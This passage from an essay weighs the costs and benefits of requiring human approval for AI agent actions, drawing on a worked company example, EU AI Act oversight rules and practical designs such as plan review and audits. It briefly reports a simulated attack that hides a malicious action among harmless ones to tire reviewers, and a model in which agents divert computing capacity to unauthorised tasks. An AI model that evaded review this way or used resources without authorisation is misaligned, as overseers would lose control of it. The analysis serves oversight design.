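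No person reviewed the answers in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and calculated how far that figure could fall before each policy failed. Sonnet 5's policy would still pass if reviewers were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's needed 81%. Small differences between systems may also come from the way they report confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and its only passing policy sent every answer to a person.

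A target of this kind suits frequent errors of similar size. It would mislead the invented company, whose agents' actions are harmless 99.99% of the time without review. The agents would meet a 99.9% target with no approval, even though their riskiest actions are well worth checking. For such cases, READY allows an extra limit on rare, severe losses.

### The invented company's monthly totals

The totals combine the costs of oversight with the harm that remains.

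| Each month | No approval | Approve everything | Approve the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, waiting and untried tasks | $0 | $110,000 | $15,800 |
| Harm in approved tools | $200,000 | $154,800 | $117,600 |
| Harm in unmonitored tools | $0 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $304,800 | $141,400 |
| Total with the rare disaster | $700,000 | $741,800 | $445,400 |

Requiring approval for everything costs $104,800 a month more than requiring none. The checks cost $54,800 more than the harm they prevent. Tasks that go untried add $30,000, and the greater danger of work that moves to unmonitored tools adds $20,000.

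Including the rare disaster raises the average loss from a harmful action to $70,000. An average check is then worth 98 cents and costs 89 cents, so it passes the rule for one action. But the policy as a whole still costs $41,800 more than no approval because of untried tasks and diverted work, which the rule leaves out. A company that tests only single checks could therefore adopt a policy that loses money.

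The comparison depends heavily on the catch rate. Requiring approval for every action is cheaper than requiring none only if reviewers catch more than 72% of harmful actions, or more than 21% if the costs include the rare disaster. Reviewers would be unlikely to reach 72% over 90,000 prompts a month. But 21% is not far above the assumed 14%, and volunteers in short experiments did much better. If the company takes the rare disaster seriously, it should measure its own catch rate before deciding that requiring approval for every action is worse than requiring none.

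The selective policy has a larger lead over requiring approval for every action. Without the rare disaster, requiring approval for everything would cost $150,000 a month even if reviewers caught every harmful action, which is more than the selective policy costs with reviewers who catch half of the harmful actions they see. With the disaster, requiring approval for everything would be cheaper only if its reviewers caught more than 61% while reviewers under the selective policy still caught half. If reviewers were equally good under both policies, the selective policy would always be cheaper.

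That lead depends on how well the company can tell which actions are risky. The totals are calculated as if the 5% of actions it judges riskiest include 80% of the harmful ones. If they included only 5% of the harmful ones, as a random choice would, the selective policy would cost $214,900 without the disaster, more than no approval. It is cheaper than no approval as long as they include at least a fifth of the harmful actions.

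The totals also leave out the value of the work that agents complete. If that work is worth less than the harm and the cost of oversight under the best policy, the company should not use agents for it.

### Losses that an average hides

In an average, one loss of $50 million counts the same as 2,500 losses of $20,000. A company can pay for the small losses as they occur, but the large one might bankrupt it, and no later savings would help. Instead of relying on the average, the company can set a limit on the chance of a disaster and choose the cheapest policy within that limit.

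At the invented company, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 11% with no approval, 10% if people must approve every action and 7% under the selective policy. If the owners will accept no more than 5%, none of the three policies is good enough. More approval prompts of the same quality would not lower the chance enough, so the company would have to limit what agents can do.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes a simpler approach to irreversible harm, requiring an agent to ask a person before any irreversible action, however confident the agent is. The rule is easy to apply and needs no estimate of the loss, but it treats sending a routine email the same as releasing a customer database, since nobody can undo either. It works best if the company first makes most actions reversible, for instance by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes.

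Losses to outsiders are harder to include. If each harmful action also cost the invented company's customers $20,000, the average check would be worth 56 cents, still less than it costs, and a check on a risky action would be worth $32. But counting these losses does not make the result fair to customers, because the company keeps the savings from weaker checks, while a customer whose medical records leak may have gained nothing from the agent. Compensation would shift part of the loss to the company, but it would not make the records private again.

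Some losses also depend on what all companies do together. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to tasks nobody authorised. The more they divert, the more likely it is that a loss will hit every firm. Each firm ignores its own small effect on that shared risk, so firms may invest too much in AI. Extra checking by every firm does not necessarily help, because in the model it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can make people better off. This result is theoretical, so a company can't use it to decide how many prompts to have, but it suggests that companies acting alone will not deal with shared risks properly.

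If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant's right to have a person review the case does not depend on whether the review costs less than the mistake. The company should decide which reviews it owes people, then use the cost comparison to choose among the policies that include them. It should still measure how well those reviews work, because an applicant gains little from a reviewer who approves whatever the agent decided.

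### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. The duty applies to high-risk AI systems, including those used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that only tidies a company's code.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended to July 27, 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The article does not require a person to approve every action, so a policy that requires approval for only some actions can comply if it suits the risk.

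The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A company covered by this rule must keep the second person even if a cost-benefit analysis favours using only one.

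Companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the text from before the July amendments, also requires these companies to keep logs for at least six months, tell workers before using such a system at work, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

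These oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the amendments moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed fields and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in technical standards and national arrangements made compliance harder than expected.

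Once the rules apply, a company could formally comply with them and still have poor oversight. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in the design and setting of the work. A reviewer who knows about automation bias but has 20 seconds for each prompt may still miss most harmful actions.

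### How much caution to accept while the risks are unclear

The precautionary principle allows people to act against serious harm before they have firm evidence of it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how the principle spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies. The paper also discusses whether the principle requires or only justifies action against possibly irreversible damage, and how much weight costs and benefits should have. A company faces the same questions when it introduces an agent it knows little about.

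The best argument for extra caution is that a company can relax a strict rule later but cannot undo a disaster. The company may also be underestimating the danger, since a new agent has no track record. Competition, meanwhile, pushes companies towards too little oversight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automation is falling faster than the cost of human checking, so companies will be tempted to use agents without checks and let hidden risks build up. On this view, some excess caution offsets that pressure.

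The reply is that delay also harms people. Heart patients died waiting for timolol, though the exact number is uncertain. A strict rule can also increase the danger it was meant to reduce, as the infant-seat rule would have done by leading more families to drive. At the invented company, requiring human approval for every action creates a higher chance of disaster than requiring it for only the riskiest 5%, even though it looks more cautious. Precaution can justify a burdensome check that works, but not one that leaves people less safe.

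A delay is useful only if the company uses the time to find and reduce risks. Suppose that postponing a new agent for three months costs $180,000 in lost savings, and that tests during those months would find and remove a 1% chance of a $50 million loss. The delay would prevent an expected loss of $500,000, so the company should wait. If the chance is 0.1%, the delay is worth only $50,000. It breaks even at a chance of 0.36%, about 1 in 280. If nobody runs the tests, the company loses $180,000 and learns nothing about the danger.

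Companies should therefore be most cautious when a loss would be irreversible and waiting would help them understand the risk. Both conditions hold when a company first gives an agent access to customer records. By the agent's thousandth edit to a file with a backup, waiting would teach the company little, and the edit could be undone.

### Practical choices

The simplest way to cut prompts is to approve plans instead of steps. Suppose the invented company's 100,000 actions belong to 5,000 tasks. If reading a plan takes two minutes and the agent waits another two, each plan costs about $3.67 to check. If ten of the tasks each include one harmful action, a plan has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to harm, so checking plans is worth the cost if reviewers catch at least 9% of the bad ones. Reviewers are more likely to catch a problem in a plan than in a single command, because they can see what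 the agent is trying to do.

However, an agent may depart from its plan. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that the software around the agent let routine work continue within declared limits and call a person when the agent reaches those limits, behaves unusually or runs up costs. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends similar checkpoints for AI in science. An agent can explore ideas freely, but a person reviews its work before the agent starts testing a hypothesis, and reviews it more closely before anyone asserts a result.

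Limiting what agents can reach may be worth more than any approval policy. If such limits keep every loss in the invented company's approved tools below $1 million, as in the previous section, requiring no approval would cost at most $210,000 a month, including the rare disaster. That is less than half the $445,400 that the selective policy costs without the limits. Adding the limits to the selective policy would lower its cost to about $157,300, most of it from ordinary harm. The company could therefore spend up to $288,000 a month on the limits before they stopped being worthwhile, and it should set them up before it debates approval prompts.

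Software can do most of the routine checking. Reid and colleagues suggest automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions, and human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact or directed outside the company. Suppose the invented company uses only an automated check, which stops 70% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. These figures are close to the pessimistic end of Anthropic's results for its own product. The remaining harm would cost $60,000 a month. Even if each of the 400 false alarms ended a task worth $150, the total would be $120,000, less than the selective policy's $141,400, though this excludes the cost of running the check. Other companies' agents might be harder to check, so each company should measure both rates itself.

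Sending fewer routine actions to people may also make an attack harder. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to a person, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. Like Turan's other results, these depend on an assumed fatigue curve.

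Audits can replace approval when the company can still undo the action. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* proposes automated checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review only when the stakes are high. Auditors also need the power to fix the problems they find. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to pause the work, remove the agent's access and reverse its actions. If a company holds deletions for 48 hours, as Railway does, an audit has to happen within that time to be useful.

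Finally, each rule should have a review date. When a company introduces a check, it should write down the harm the check is meant to prevent and the estimates of *p*, *h*, *L* and *c* that justified it. Six months later, somebody should compare those estimates with the record since then. The review should come sooner if the agent changes. READY requires a new test for a new model, tool or kind of work, but only a new calculation if the target or the price of a reviewer's time changes.

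A check on routine actions should end on its review date unless somebody can show that it still does more good than harm. A check against a rare disaster should stay in place by default, because six months without a disaster are likely whether or not the check works. The company should end that check only after it has changed the agent's access so that the disaster can no longer happen, or has found a better way to prevent it.
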